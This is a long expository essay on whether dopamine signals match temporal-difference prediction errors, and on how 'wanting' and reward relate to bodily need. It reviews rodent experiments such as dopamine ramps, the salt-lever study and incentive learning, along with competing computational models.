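When a rat runs a familiar route to a reward it fully expects, a simple TD model predicts no errors along the way. *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards* (Howe, Tierney and colleagues, 2013) reports that dopamine instead rose steadily as rats ran through a maze to chocolate milk. These ramps appeared in 75% of recording sessions in the ventral striatum and 42% in part of the dorsal striatum. They reached about the same peak on slow runs as on fast ones, so they did not simply track elapsed time. In a maze where both directions required the same turns over the same distance, the ramps were larger on the way to the larger reward. When the experimenters swapped the large and small rewards in other mazes, the larger ramps then occurred on the way to the large reward's new location.

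This signal looks more like value than prediction error, since value also rises as a reward gets closer. Howe and colleagues suggest that it could sustain an animal's effort over a long approach, which a brief burst at the start would be unlikely to do.

However, a TD error can also ramp if estimated value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. Suppose four successive positions have estimated values of 1, 4, 9 and 16, with no discounting and no reward until the end. The errors between them are 3, 5 and 7. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward change to the model. But without discounting, every position on a route that is certain to end in reward has the same true value, so these estimates are wrong and further learning should flatten them. The explanation works only if something preserves the steep shape of the brain's estimates, such as a limit on how the brain represents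 distance.

Virtual reality experiments can test whether dopamine ramps represent value or prediction error. If a mouse suddenly jumps forward along a virtual track, value should rise and stay high, whereas prediction error should rise and then fall back. Kim, Malik and colleagues used experiments of this kind in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (2020) and concluded that ramps are prediction errors. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* (2022) reached the same conclusion from recordings in the VTA during navigation.

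It is less clear whether ramps fade with practice. In Collins, Greenfield and colleagues (2016), *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, the rise began earlier and earlier as rats learned a sequence of actions. Eventually only a brief response to the first, unexpected sign of reward remained, as TD learning would predict. But *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* (2023) found ramps that stayed stable through 14 days of training. If ramps are prediction errors, they should shrink as predictions improve, so stable ramps are hard to explain this way unless something keeps the predictions wrong.

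### Different signals in different places

Early recordings suggested that dopamine neurons all carry much the same signal. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, found similar responses in the VTA and the substantia nigra. Later work showed that dopamine neurons differ in gene expression and activity according to where they project, and that many do not signal reward prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa locate the clearest prediction error signals in the pathway from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens.

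TD learning can accommodate some of this variety. In *A Spectrum of Time Horizons for Dopamine Signals*, Wei, Mohebi and Berke report prediction errors in three parts of the striatum, with the longest time horizon in the ventral part and the shortest in the outer dorsal part. In TD terms, these regions have different discount factors. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 35% of its value with a factor of 0.9 per second, but only about 0.1% with a factor of 0.5. A brain that uses several factors could learn from both immediate and later rewards.

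The tail of the striatum is harder to accommodate. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on the left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped without it. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this signal as an action prediction error:

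action prediction error = action taken − predicted probability of that action

If the mouse turns left when the predicted probability of a left turn is 0.5, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the prediction has risen to 0.9, the same turn produces an error of only 0.1. In the policy-gradient example, the change in preference for the chosen action is proportional to this same quantity multiplied by the return. The error here leaves out the return, so learning from it makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever it did, regardless of the outcome.

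The recordings fitted this description. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed or turning did not account for most of the decline. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the movement was the same. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became biased towards that choice over the session. But the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, which suggests it wasn't rewarding in itself.

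A system like this can't learn the task alone. In a computer model, it kept choosing left and right at random because it had done so before. When Greenstreet and colleagues combined it with an actor and critic that learned from reward, the model learned faster than the actor and critic did alone. Reward first taught the actor which choice to make, and repetition then stored the same choice in the tail. The mice showed a similar transfer. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

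Dopamine in the tail may signal more than the action prediction error. Other laboratories have found that it responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

### Learning more from rarer rewards

Another challenge concerns how much an animal learns from each reward. In a TD algorithm, the step size sets this amount, and engineers are free to choose it. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that in mice the amount depends on the time since the last reward. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received sugar water. The experimenters varied only the time until the next tone and counted how many trials passed before the mice began to lick in anticipation.

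| Time between trials | Trials per day | Average trials needed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 |
| 1 minute | 50 | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 |

For waits of 30 seconds to 10 minutes between trials, mice that waited ten times as long needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so total training time stayed about the same. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials in the one-minute group and 4 in the ten-minute group. The rule did not hold for waits of an hour, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

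Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those given fifty. Keeping them in the apparatus for most of an hour afterwards did not speed up their learning. In another group, only half the tones led to sugar water, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones. These mice needed about 45 rewards to learn instead of 94, so they did not need more tones. Leaving out rewards did weaken their eventual licking, and two of the ten mice never learned to lick in anticipation.

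Another result from the same mice is hard to explain with the standard model. Under that model, a missing reward should produce a negative error once a cue has gained value. But the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 missing rewards, while the dip in dopamine at the time of the missing reward appeared only after about 107.

Burke and colleagues explain their results with a model they call ANCCR (adjusted net contingency of causal relations). A TD learner predicts forwards from the cue. ANCCR looks backwards from the reward, estimating how often the cue came before it, and then converts this into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

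P(reward follows cue) = P(cue precedes reward) × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

For example, suppose a tone sounds 20 times and food comes 10 times, 9 of them after the tone. The backward probability is 9/10 = 0.9. There are half as many rewards as tones, so the forward probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which matches the direct count of 9 tones out of 20 followed by food.

The model updates the backward probability only when a reward arrives, but it updates the two rates continuously. The probability and the rates must cover the same stretch of past experience for the calculation to make sense. So if rewards become ten times rarer, each one must count ten times as much, which is the rule the mice followed. In this model, dopamine controls the backward learning, and so affects how fast the animal learns, rather than carrying a TD error.

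*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), the first major test of ANCCR, reported that all eight of its experiments favoured the model over TD learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use ANCCR to explain dopamine ramps, which the model predicts when trials follow one another quickly. They acknowledge that the model does not easily explain why ramps weakened with training in one navigation study.

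The 2026 results are strong evidence against TD learning with a fixed step size, but weaker evidence against TD learning in general. When Burke and colleagues made the step size of a TD model grow with the time between rewards, the model fit the animals' behaviour almost as well as ANCCR did, though it still learned too slowly when trials were far apart and did not reproduce the final dopamine responses. They object that this change is ad hoc, since nothing in TD learning justifies it. That is a good reason to prefer ANCCR for now, but a brain could still learn from TD errors while another process sets the step size.

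### Richer kinds of error

Some dopamine neurons respond to neutral or unpleasant events, which is a problem for the hypothesis that they signal reward prediction errors. In *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling*, Schultz (2016) extends the hypothesis to account for this, arguing that the response has two components. The neurons first react briefly to almost any noticeable event, before the brain has identified it, and then signal its value relative to expectation. On this view, a loud noise can trigger a burst just by being noticeable, even if the animal does not find it rewarding.

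Another extension, distributional coding, explains why neurons with the same general role respond differently to the same reward. Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard proposed it in 2020, borrowing from algorithms that learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. In their account, each neuron still signals a TD error, but relative to its own prediction. Suppose a cue leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and none the other half. An ordinary TD learner settles on 5. An optimistic learner, which gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones, settles on 7.5, and a pessimistic learner with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the optimistic learner has a negative error and the pessimistic one a positive error. Dabney and colleagues found this kind of variation among dopamine neurons in mice, and could partly reconstruct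 the range of rewards from it.

In other extensions, the error concerns more than the amount of reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when one reward replaced another that was about equally valuable. Some researchers explain this by proposing that the brain learns several values in parallel, each for a different feature of the situation. Others propose that dopamine signals errors in many kinds of predictions, including which event will come next. This would explain why stimulating dopamine neurons made rats associate a cue with a worthless event. But a theory that allows errors about almost anything is harder to refute, and it lacks the simplicity that made the original match impressive.

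### How much of the rule is shared

The best-supported part of the comparison is that animals learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened, partly through dopamine sent from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens. In simple tasks, where a cue predicts a reward of a certain size at a certain time, this dopamine signal closely resembles the TD error. In richer tasks, it also seems to contain information about what is coming that a single value would leave out. The spacing results suggest that the standard algorithm lacks whatever sets the pace of learning, even in a simple task.

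The case is weaker for the rest of the striatum. Some dorsal regions receive reward prediction errors over shorter time horizons, but others receive dopamine signals related to movement. Researchers have not established that the dorsal striatum as a whole works like the actor in an actor–critic system. In the 2025 experiments, the main teaching signal in the tail of the striatum did not depend on reward. A practised mouse may therefore choose the correct port because repetition changed its synapses, even though reward first led it to make that choice.

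## Is wanting a stored value, or is it worked out afresh each time?

If dopamine carries something like a TD error, the pull of a cue could simply be the value that this error has trained, as McClure, Daw and Montague proposed in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003). Incentive salience is the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's term for the attraction that a reward or its cue holds at a given moment. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not involve a conscious desire. McClure and colleagues equated it with expected future reward, which a TD learner stores as a cached value. On this view, the café sign's pull on the woman depends on how much reward her past meals have taught her to expect, and it stays the same until further experience changes that value.

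In their model, dopamine trains the values and also affects what the animal does at that moment. A simulated rat considers one step at a time, works out the TD error the step would bring, and takes the step with a certain probability:

probability of acting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × (TD error − b)))

Here m sets how strongly the error influences the choice, and b is the strength of a drug that blocks dopamine. Suppose m is 2 and a step towards food has an error of 0.5. Without the drug, the probability of taking the step is about 0.73, so the rat considers it 1.4 times on average before taking it. If b is 1, the probability falls to about 0.27 and the average rises to 3.7. The rat still gets to the food, but more slowly.

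This matches an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, who trained rats to run through a maze to a bottle of sugar water. When the experimenters blocked dopamine in the nucleus accumbens or inhibited the VTA, the rats ran much more slowly. But if someone moved them to the bottle, they drank a normal amount.

The model also explains a slower effect. Rats on a low dose of a dopamine blocker ran normally at first, then gradually slowed on a second day of testing a week later, much like rats that no longer found food at the end of the run. In the model, the drug also subtracts b from the error that trains the values. A fully expected reward should produce an error of 0, but the drug makes the error negative, so the stored value falls even though the food still comes.

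A single stored number therefore explains a lot, but it can change only through new experience. Berridge and Robinson think wanting can change without new experience.

### Wanting, liking and learning

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, distinguish three components that usually occur together. Liking is the pleasure of receiving a reward, wanting is its motivational pull, and learning includes the associations and predictions that an animal forms about it. The evidence for separating them comes from cases where one changes without another.

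Researchers judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching it stick out its tongue and lick its paws after a sweet one, or gape after a disgusting one. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed such evidence and added a study of animals with depleted dopamine. They concluded that dopamine provides a reward's incentive salience, rather than its pleasure or the learning that predicts it. Their later review, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, traces wanting to large, robust brain systems that include the mesolimbic dopamine pathway, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that don't need dopamine.

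*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that mice that cannot make dopamine would starve with tasty food all around them, because they don't approach it. To feed themselves, they need a daily dose of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine. Yet they can climb the walls of their cage, and if someone helps them eat, they eat normal amounts and prefer sugar to less tasty food.

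These findings are strong evidence that dopamine is not the brain's pleasure signal. They are weaker evidence that wanting differs from a cached value, because an animal in McClure and colleagues' model also needs dopamine to act on its values. The 1998 conclusion about learning now looks too strong, because later optogenetic experiments showed that a burst of dopamine can make rats learn about a cue. Animals may have several ways to learn what predicts food, only some of which need dopamine.

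If values guide an animal's choices, it is not obvious what liking is for. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that it helps with a problem of timing. What matters for survival is a food's nutrients, but the gut takes a long time to assess them, and by then the animal has done many other things. Taste provides an immediate guess. Dayan adds this guess to the TD error:

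error = reward + (change in liking) + (value of next situation) − (value of current situation)

Suppose a food is worth 1 and its nutrients register ten steps after the animal eats it. An ordinary TD learner gets no error until then, and the value spreads back one step at a time over many meals. But if a sweet taste raises liking from 0 to 1, the error is 1 as soon as the animal starts to eat, so it immediately learns something about how it found the food. When the nutrients register, liking returns to 0 and the reward of 1 offsets the drop. If the food has no nutrients, the drop produces an error of −1, which gradually cancels what the animal learned from the taste.

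Engineers call this method potential-based shaping. It speeds up learning without changing the values the animal ends up with. Some rats ignored a bar that sent nutrients straight to their stomachs until the infusion came with a taste of saccharin. Shaping might explain this, since the taste would have been an immediate sign that pressing was worthwhile. Dayan's proposal also allows an animal to want a food it doesn't much like, if the food is nourishing enough. But the values still come from TD learning, so the proposal doesn't explain how wanting could change before the animal has eaten anything.

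### When the cue itself becomes attractive

In a common experiment with rats, a lever comes out of the wall for a few seconds and then food drops into a dish. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the food, but some rats still approach the lever and sniff, nibble or bite it. Psychologists call these rats sign-trackers. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish and wait, and some rats alternate between the two.

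Heck and colleagues report that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food. In trained sign-trackers, dopamine surges when the lever appears, whereas in goal-trackers it hardly rises at the lever and continues to respond to the food. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from learning to sign-track but not to goal-track. If dopamine only carried a prediction error, its response should move from the food to the lever in both groups, since both have learned to predict the food. These results suggest that a rat can learn what a cue predicts without becoming attracted to the cue.

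Some researchers try to reconcile this with the error hypothesis by proposing that sign-trackers rely more on model-free learning and goal-trackers more on a model of what comes next. In support of this, sign-trackers keep approaching the lever after the food has become less palatable or stopped coming, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. If so, the lever's attraction would be a cached value that only some rats use.

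Sign-trackers are also more likely to take drugs and to relapse when they meet a drug cue. In Berridge and Robinson's incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact for a long time afterwards. Drug cues then trigger intense wanting, even if the user no longer enjoys the drug much or expects to. This wanting can continue long after withdrawal symptoms have ended. Heck and colleagues note that it happens in goal-trackers too.

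Craving a drug without enjoying it is hard to explain if wanting and liking are the same thing, but easier to explain if wanting is a cached value. A drug that releases dopamine directly could produce a positive prediction error at every dose, so its stored value would keep rising however little pleasure it gave. To decide between the theories, we need a case where an animal's wanting changes without any new experience of the reward.

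### A salt cue that had only ever been disgusting

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*) created such a case with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. Rats normally find water this salty disgusting: it was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats could neither cause nor prevent the squirts.

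After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected two drugs that produce an intense appetite for salt by mimicking the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this state was new to them. The next day, the levers appeared without any squirts, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good.

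The salt lever attracted the rats the first time it appeared after the injections. They approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever came out. The sugar lever was as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers. The change didn't depend on whether a rat had been a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker in an earlier test.

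Most of the rats also began to show signs of liking, such as licking their paws, while the salt lever was out. Later that day, the experimenters gave them the strong salt water again, and the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of liking as they had on any earlier day. But this pleasant experience did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they had not tasted the salt water since the day they had liked it.

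In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. The salt lever and the salt appetite together raised Fos by about 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens and by more than 450% in the VTA. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that the appetite alone did not significantly increase it in the VTA. The strong response required both the need and a cue for something that would meet it, which is hard to explain if a bodily need simply pushes the animal to act, as in Hull's theory of drive.

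An earlier experiment in the same laboratory used a tone as the cue for salt. Once the rats had a salt appetite, neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired as strongly to this tone as to a tone that signaled sugar. Approach movements are unlikely to explain the firing, because a tone gives the rat no object to approach or nibble.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

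The result is a serious problem for the idea that wanting is a cached value. Suppose training has given the salt lever a weight of −1. The rat gets no squirts between the last training session and the first test, so it has no new outcome to learn from. The weight is still −1 when the lever appears, and the rat should avoid it. TD learning could make the value positive after the rat has tasted salt in its new state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that tasting salt lowers dopamine activity in rats with normal sodium levels but produces large peaks in rats that lack sodium. But in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything.

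We could try to save the cached value by making the body's state one of the inputs:

value = a × (lever present) + b × (salt appetite) + c × (lever present and salt appetite together)

A large b would make the salt lever attractive, but it would raise the value of the other levers by the same amount, and the rats' response to those didn't change. A large c would affect only the salt lever. But learning changes a weight only when its input is active, and these rats had never seen the lever while they had a salt appetite, so c would still have its starting value. Evolution can't have set c in advance, because wild rats never used metal levers to find salt. But evolution could have linked salt appetite to the taste of salt, and the rat would then need to learn only that the lever goes with that taste.

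Peter Dayan and Bernard Balleine had already made the general objection, in a passage that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) quote in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Animals' responses to learned cues depend directly on states such as hunger, and Dayan and Balleine argued that this counts against a simple critic with "one set of weights or parameters" leading from cues to values.

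*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, by Steven Byrnes, offers another possible explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salty things are good when salt is low, then generalised to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation but says it is worth checking. Even if it is correct, the rats had to connect the lever with saltiness and not just with something bad, so a single number for the lever would still not be enough to explain their behaviour.

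### A multiplier for the body's state

Zhang and colleagues keep the cached value but let the body's state change its effect on behaviour. They call the state factor κ (kappa). It is 1 if the animal is in the same state as during training, more than 1 if its need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if its need has shrunk:

wanting = (reward adjusted by κ) + γ × (value of next situation)

Zhang and colleagues usually multiply the reward by κ. If hunger doubles κ from 1 to 2, a food cue worth 1 becomes worth 2, and if a large meal lowers κ to 0.1, the cue becomes worth 0.1. But multiplication can't explain the salt result, because a cue worth −1 stays negative whatever positive number multiplies it, and a κ of 20 would make it much worse, at −20. For cases like this, they add the logarithm of κ instead. If κ is about 20, log κ is 3, and the cue's worth becomes −1 + 3 = +2. When κ is 1, its logarithm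 is 0 and the learned value doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues considered letting the multiplier κ be negative, but this would reverse the order of preferences. Suppose three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, with the strongest the worst. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest the best, at 3. Adding 4 to each value instead gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest is still the best. They argue that adding is more realistic, because the best option in a group often remains the best when a change in the body makes the whole group better or worse.

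In the model, the stored value stays the same, so an animal can want something more without expecting it to be better. In addiction, sensitisation would keep κ high for the drug and its cues. Zhang and colleagues tested this in rats that had learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar water. Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, and a month later the experimenters recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum.

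In the equation, κ adjusts only the reward that a cue signals directly, so it should affect the second cue far more than the first. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue is worth 0.9 and the second 1. Raising κ to 2 makes the second cue worth 2 but leaves the first at 0.9. As predicted, sensitisation and a dose of amphetamine just before the test each shifted the neurons' firing towards the second cue, and the two together shifted it more. However, the rats continued to receive sugar in these tests, so new learning is harder to rule out than in the salt experiment.

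An obvious weakness of the model is that it needs two formulas, and the choice between them depends on the result to be explained. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplication is enough if a cue has several attributes, each with its own need. In their example, a moderate salt solution provides 0.5 units of salt and does no harm. A strong one provides 1 unit but also carries a harm of −1, because too much salt in the blood is dangerous. The need to avoid this harm stays at 2, while the need for salt varies:

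| Need for salt | Wanting for the moderate solution | Wanting for the strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (some need) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 (severe need) | 1.5 | 1 |

When the need for salt is severe, the strong solution becomes attractive, but less so than the other. This approach is neater than switching formulas, but it stops working if the need rises above 4, because the strong solution then becomes the more attractive one.

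Both models describe how much a cue's pull changes, but neither explains how the brain selects the right cue. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each appetite has a separate κ, which acts most strongly on the cues for its own reward. For a salt appetite to change the pull of the salt lever but not that of the sugar lever, the rat must have stored which lever goes with salt. A value of −1 doesn't contain that information, because a lever that predicted an electric shock could have the same value.

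### Thirsty rats that did not favour sugar water

The rats in the salt experiment took their current needs into account, but rats in experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes describes, did not. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both the lever and the chain. Sugar water is much more useful than dry pellets to a thirsty animal, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

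Other rats first had sessions in which sugar water and pellets turned up from time to time, with no lever or chain. Some were hungry in these sessions and some were thirsty. All of them then had the same training as before, and the same test while thirsty. Those that had been hungry in the early sessions still showed no preference, but those that had been thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. The rats seem to have needed to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

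The effect also occurs when hunger or thirst weakens, without a switch from one to the other. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained very thirsty rats to work for a sweet solution, then tested them when they were less thirsty. The rats worked less only if they had drunk the solution before when less thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found the same with food pellets and hunger. Without that experience, rats that were no longer hungry pressed the lever as much as hungry ones.

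Two other researchers apparently failed to reproduce the result. Their thirsty rats favoured the lever at once, without any earlier experience, but the sugar water was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried a weaker solution. They suggested that it tasted to the rats much like plain water, which rats have drunk while thirsty all their lives. If so, these rats had done their incentive learning before the experiment began.

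The results from the salt lever and the sugar-water lever seem to support opposite conclusions. Rats that had never tasted salt while they needed it approached the salt lever at once, but rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty did not work for it. The levers also worked differently, since the salt water came whether or not the rat touched the lever, while the sugar water came only if the rat pressed. In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine argue that two separate processes are involved. Bodily needs directly affect how strongly a cue attracts an animal, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. When an animal chooses an action for its outcome, however, it relies on what it has learned about the value of that outcome in its present state.

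### Predicting the taste, not its value

Dayan and Berridge explain the salt result as a form of model-based prediction. The rats learned that the lever leads to a salty taste, which remains true whether salt is good or bad for them. When the lever appears, the brain works out what that taste is worth in the body's present state.

This differs from ordinary planning. The planning rat in the earlier maze example remembered what each box contained and how good it was. A rat that planned this way in the salt experiment would predict salt water, remember that it was disgusting and stay away. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge this difficulty. The rat had only unpleasant memories of the strong salt solution, so its brain had to produce a value it had never experienced.

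They suggest that the mechanism may be simple. Pavlov proposed that a cue partly activates the same sensory areas as the reward it predicts. If the lever faintly activates the brain's response to saltiness, whatever makes real salt attractive to an animal that needs it could make the lever attractive too. But animals don't always respond to a cue as they would to the reward. A hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival predicts food approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

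In their account, the rats may have failed to favour the sugar-water lever because the model that guides deliberate actions stores outcomes with their remembered values. The rats remembered sugar water as something they had enjoyed while hungry, and they had to drink it while thirsty to update that memory. This fits the results, but it is not clear why a brain that can work out salt's current value from a cue would not use the same ability to choose an action.

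Dayan and Berridge also try to explain why some cues continue to attract animals after the reward has lost its value. With long training, the prediction may become vaguer, so the cue brings to mind tasty food in general and not a particular food. If a rat then becomes ill after eating that particular food, the vague prediction may survive, and the rat keeps approaching the cue. This could explain why sign-trackers are slow to adjust, without assuming they use cached values. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a response that doesn't change could come from either a cached value or a vague prediction.

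### Learned predictions and innate circuits

In Byrnes's model, by contrast, one large learned system predicts how good things are in general, much like a critic. Many smaller systems learn to predict specific bodily events, such as the arrival of salt in the mouth. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions along with information about the state of the body. One circuit would in effect contain the rule that if the body lacks salt and salt is about to arrive, whatever the animal is doing is good.

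The salt lever would then produce the same prediction, that salt is coming, before and after the injections, and only the innate circuit's response would change. The rat would not need to remember enjoying salt, because the rule is genetic. Byrnes objects to calling this "model-based" because the innate circuit doesn't predict anything. It applies a fixed rule to a prediction from elsewhere in the brain.

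To explain the sugar-water result, Byrnes proposes that predictions of specific bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the general prediction of value can start much longer before the reward. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew. To get sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. At the lever, the specific prediction may be too weak to reach the innate circuits, so the rat relies on its general prediction of value. That prediction comes from experience, and these rats had never tasted sugar water while thirsty.

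A 1992 study by Balleine provides good evidence that the same rat can use a stored value for one action and its present hunger for another. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry were then tested while full. They still pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Lever pressing seems to have depended on a stored value, and flap opening on present hunger. Opening a flap is as deliberate as pressing a lever, so the difference between cues and actions doesn't explain this result. The smell of food at the flap may have contributed, but Byrnes reports that a more systematic study in 1995 also found that experience in the new state of hunger or fullness matters more for actions further from the reward.

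Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got near the stalls and saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is a possible counterexample. Rats pressed a lever more when they had a salt appetite, even though they had never experienced that state before. In simplified form, there was salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and for the other half it opened the plain-water door. The remaining door opened by itself. When the rats had a salt appetite and the doors stayed shut, both groups pressed the lever equally often. A learned link between the lever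 and salt can't explain this, since for half the rats the lever had never produced salt. Byrnes thinks the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

His account covers more of the evidence than the other explanations, partly because he can adjust how fast each prediction fades. He admits that even his own framework can often explain an experiment in several ways. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further ahead than the watermelon story suggests. After gagging on the fruit, for example, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach turn just thinking about it.

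### A separate value for each kind of reward

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, has proposed a mechanism that stays closer to ordinary TD learning. Instead of one value for each situation, the brain learns several, one for each kind of reward, such as salt, sugar or water. The body's needs then determine how much each of them counts:

total value = (need for salt × salt value) + (need for sugar × sugar value) + …

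Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1 and a sugar value of 0, and the sugar lever has the reverse. Normally, a strong dose of salt has a weight of −1 and sugar has a weight of 1, so the levers are worth −1 and 1. If a salt appetite changes the weight of salt to 1, both levers are worth 1. The salt lever becomes attractive at once and the sugar lever stays the same, as in the experiment. The rat uses stored values throughout and never has to imagine a taste or plan ahead, but it works out each lever's total afresh whenever its needs change.

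The method is exact as long as the policy stays the same, because the return is a sum of rewards, and so the value of a weighted mixture of rewards is the same weighted mixture of their values. Millidge also argues that the mechanism must be simple and ancient, because even insects, which have no cortex, adjust what they seek to what their bodies need. He notes that dopamine neurons vary in what they respond to, which would make sense if different neurons trained different values, but this evidence is indirect.

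The flap experiment is harder for this model to explain. A change in hunger should alter the value of food at the lever as well as at the flap, since both lead to the same pellets, but the rats changed their behaviour only at the flap. Millidge's mechanism might control responses close to a reward while another system controls the rest, but nothing in the model explains such a division.

The separate values also depend on what the animal used to do, which suggests a way to test the model against planning. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with both salt and sugar, and a rat with normal sodium levels always takes the sugar. The salt value of the corridor is then 0, because the rat has never eaten salt after going down it. If the rat suddenly needs salt, its stored values give it no new reason to enter the corridor, however heavily salt now counts. A rat that plans would go in, because it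 remembers what is in the room and can work out what salt is now worth.

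## What counts as reward for a person?

Every account of wanting so far assumes that the brain treats some things, such as salt or sugar, as rewards. In a computer, it is easy to check what counts as a reward because someone has written the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each event brings. Nobody wrote one for people, so researchers have to work out what a person's reward function is, or whether people have one.

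In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) point out that a video game sends its score to an artificial player through a dedicated input, but nature gives people no such input. A person gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the brain has to decide how good they are. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

In standard reinforcement learning, reward both updates the agent's values and is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that it is hard to find anything in people that does both. An innate circuit can detect the taste of sugar, but that taste seems too crude to be what a person ultimately pursues. A mathematician may ultimately want to prove a theorem, but no innate circuit can recognise a proof.

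### A reward function from evolution

The usual answer is that evolution fixed the reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one search inside another. Each animal searches during its lifetime for behaviour that earns reward, while evolution searches for the reward function whose learners do best:

best reward function = the one that gives the highest average fitness to agents that learn from it

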